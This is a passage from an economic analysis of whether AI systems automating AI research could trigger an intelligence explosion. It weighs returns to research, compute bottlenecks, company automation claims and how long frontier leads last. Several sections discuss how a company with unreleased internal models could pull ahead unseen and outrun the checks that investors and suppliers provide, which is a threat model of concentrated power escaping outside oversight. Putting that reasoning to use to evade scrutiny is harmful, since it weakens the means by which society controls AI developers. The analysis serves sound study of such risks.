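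The return for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while the return for efficiency is just above it at 1.07. Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He says this is not the probability of an explosion. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

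The capability figure may overstate how much of a company's research a model can do, because METR's 96 tasks have clear endings and known completion times, and much of that research has neither. A model that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks also can't take over every job that lasts eight hours.

The efficiency figure is also fragile, because it depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. But each year AI companies have also roughly tripled the number of chips those researchers have for experiments. If staff and chips count equally as research effort, *r* falls from 1.07 to about 0.94, which turns a slight acceleration into a slight slowdown. Tadepalli's model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers, and he says it can't show whether a shortage of computing for experiments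 or training would stop the process.

### Whether experiments hold everything up

AI researchers need chips to test new ideas for training models. If a company suddenly had a million excellent AI researchers, most of them might have to wait for a turn on the cluster. How much this would hold the company back depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and chips, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. A bakery can switch from a gas oven to an electric one if gas becomes expensive, so its elasticity between them is high. Its elasticity between flour and bakers is close to zero, because hiring more bakers can't make up for a lack of flour.

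The table below shows how much research effort rises when a company gets far more labour but no more computing for experiments. It assumes that the two inputs matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | With 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 30-fold |

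If the elasticity is below 1, no amount of extra labour can push past a certain limit. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion driven by software alone would then require φ to be above 1, meaning that each advance made the next one easier. If that were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, and they haven't. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that *r* exceed 1.

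Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies gave each researcher much more of it, as companies do when one input can replace the other. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

They then changed one assumption. Useful experiments may have to get larger as models do, so the relevant input may be the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford rather than its raw computing. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than pay did. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

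The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no figures for research computing in most of those years, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs that year. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the result much, but if the true ratio changed over the years, it could badly distort the result, especially in the second version.

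Barnett's count of innovations suggests that clever researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, but the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small experiments can miss the most valuable changes. AIs that do research might become better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. That would relax the limit, but if it multiplied the value of each experiment by a fixed amount, it would only delay the point where researchers run short of experiments.

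If experiments limit the pace of research, a company's lead should depend mostly on its share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using fairly similar amounts of computing at the end of 2025, so none of them would have been far ahead. An elasticity well above 1 would make it much easier for a company to break away, since it could use a better model to speed up its research without waiting for more chips.

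### What people have measured so far

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research its models perform. According to Tadepalli, the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far each was automated. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check them.

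That is a very fast rise, yet Anthropic also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. Even under Tadepalli's more generous assumption about how tasks combine, the speedup at 26% would be at most about 2.2-fold. AI also helps people with tasks it doesn't lead, so the real effect could be larger than this calculation suggests, but the share would probably have to rise much further before a lasting twofold acceleration became likely.

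OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration*, saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. Such a system could save a company a lot of labour without much affecting what the company decides to work on.

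Outside tests are rarer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two research papers that had not yet come out. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the tests with an OpenAI model gave a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the test is valuable because the judges had worked on the same questions and had no reason to favor the company that made the model.

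*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to turn the companies' reports into a test of whether progress is already feeding on itself. It multiplies three quantities:

- **The return to research**, which is *r*. The paper sets it at 1, because methods and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.
- **The effect of better methods on ability.** Raising efficiency by a factor of about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
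- **The effect of ability on research.** This is how much more research effort a company gets from a model that scores one point higher.

The product has to be greater than 1, so with the first two quantities at 1 and 6.5, each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would alone have to make Anthropic's researchers 15% more productive.

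The best available figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The paper compares this with early 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude has gained 16 points on the index since then, so a fourfold improvement is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold improvement over those 16 points. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

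This is probably the right conclusion about the average since early 2025. The fourfold figure is likely too high, because people who like a tool tend to exaggerate the time it saves and because engineering is only part of research. But the average could hide a recent change. If nearly all of the improvement came with the last eight points, the improvement over those points would be 17% per point, just above the threshold.

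The other two quantities are also uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been rising much faster than the paper assumes, and methods have not improved faster in response, then *r* is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

AI progress has looked steady from outside the companies. Epoch AI's index has risen at about the same rate since September 2024, while AI went from completing programmers' lines of code to writing most of Anthropic's code. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, emphasized this steady rise in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His evidence counts against any large acceleration that had already reached released models. It is weaker evidence about the next two years, because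 the cases in the table above also stay close together for a while before they separate.

An acceleration could also be real but brief. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a training process with two steps that cost the same. If AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by at most half, however much AI improves that step further. Optimizing code also stops helping once the code uses all of a chip's capacity. A company that gets such a boost first might move ahead for a few months and then slow down, giving its rivals time to find the same savings.

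### Seven weeks at the top

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top place on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed hands 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. The frontier usually advances 14 points a year on this index, or less than two points in seven weeks. So most leads have been small and short, as Hanson would have expected.

The index covers only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months outsiders could not compare its best model with others. That is several times as long as the usual stay at the top of the index. A company could use an unreleased model for its own research, and the published scores would look normal until it released something much better. Rivals may also have unreleased models, so the company can easily overestimate its lead.

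Past turnover is also a less reliable guide to the future than to the past, because the process might be about to change. If *r* is above 1, the leader could stay only a few months ahead while its advantage in ability grew. To notice this, outsiders would need to know how much better each company's internal models are than its released ones, and how much research those internal models do. Companies now publish some information about the latter, but usually as a single percentage.

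### Investors, suppliers and customers

Even a company with the best model in the world depends on others to sell or rent it chips and to pay for them. AI companies have financed most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Investors who put in tens of billions of dollars want to know what they are paying for, so a company would find it hard to raise that money while keeping its progress completely secret.

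Suppliers can influence how an AI company is run. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, partly because Microsoft, which provided OpenAI's computing and much of its money, had offered jobs to him and any staff who followed him. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff and its main backer. People who live near data centres also have some power. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

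An AI company uses the same chips to serve customers and to do research. A company that uses half of its computing to serve customers could move that half to research, but this would double its research computing only once, and the company would lose the revenue that pays for next year's chips. It also can't count on high prices while rivals sell something nearly as good. Most customers, such as hospitals, banks and factories, won't pay much for a general model until other firms have adapted it to their needs, and those firms take some of the profit.

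Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further and argues that a company could not build a broadly superhuman AI without the outside world, even if money were no problem. In his view, models become good at what they can practise. One firm that makes training exercises for AI companies described an engineer spending a week on an exercise to correct a single failing. Models learned programming unusually easily because the internet is full of programs. For most other work, it has descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the job. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion, which Claude can discuss convincingly but doesn't play very well.

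A more efficient learning method would not help much if the data don't exist. Simulations would not solve the problem either, he thinks, because the AI researchers could not tell whether a simulated customer or voter behaved like a real one. He points out that on one popular test, software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accepted. Some information also doesn't exist until people make choices, such as which of two products to buy. A sealed-off data centre would therefore keep improving at its own tests without getting much better at running a company or winning a war. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

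Reed admits that parts of this are guesswork. His argument is convincing about sales, politics and management, where success depends on how particular people react. It is much weaker for AI research, programming and breaking into computers, because a program can often check the result by itself. Those are also the skills a company would need to improve its own models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also allows for fast progress in a narrow set of skills and slow progress in the rest of the economy. A company could then be far better than its rivals at AI research while its products for most customers remained fairly ordinary.

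The need for real-world data does not necessarily shorten leads, either. The company with the most customers gets the most data, which helps it improve its product and attract more customers. Reed himself suggests that AI companies may take over whole lines of business to get the data they need. But the owners of valuable data might instead sell it to every AI company, and then none would gain an advantage from it.

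### Buying from everyone and keeping the gains

An AI company with all these connections could not break away alone, but it would not necessarily have to share the benefits. ASML buys its mirrors and lasers from other companies, yet no other company can make its machines. An AI company could pay the market price for chips, electricity and data and keep whatever it earned above that. Its suppliers would share in the gains only if they could raise their prices, and a company that rents from several suppliers can switch to another if one raises its prices.

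*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how this could become a feedback loop inside one company. A better model brings in more revenue or investment, which buys more chips and data to build an even better one. An economy as a whole can't quickly expand its supply of chips just by spending more, but a single company can outbid others with little effect on the price. The paper says this is already happening and warns that a small difference in technical skill between companies could lead to a large difference in power.

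The loop works less well for companies that are already enormous. OpenAI was using about 8% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It could double its share fewer than four times before it needed every AI chip in existence, and prices would rise steeply long before that. Its rivals also have loops of their own, with comparable revenue and investors. Software is the only input a company could multiply a thousandfold without anyone else's permission, so how far one company can pull ahead depends mostly on *r* and on how well it can keep its methods secret.

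The speed also affects the suppliers' bargaining power. At *r* = 1.2, the example company would go from its tenth doubling to its twentieth in less than nine months. Contracts for computing often last for years, so the company could finish before its suppliers could renegotiate. At a steady six months per doubling, the same improvement would take five years. In that time its contracts would come up for renewal, some of its best researchers would leave for other companies, and rivals could study several generations of its products.
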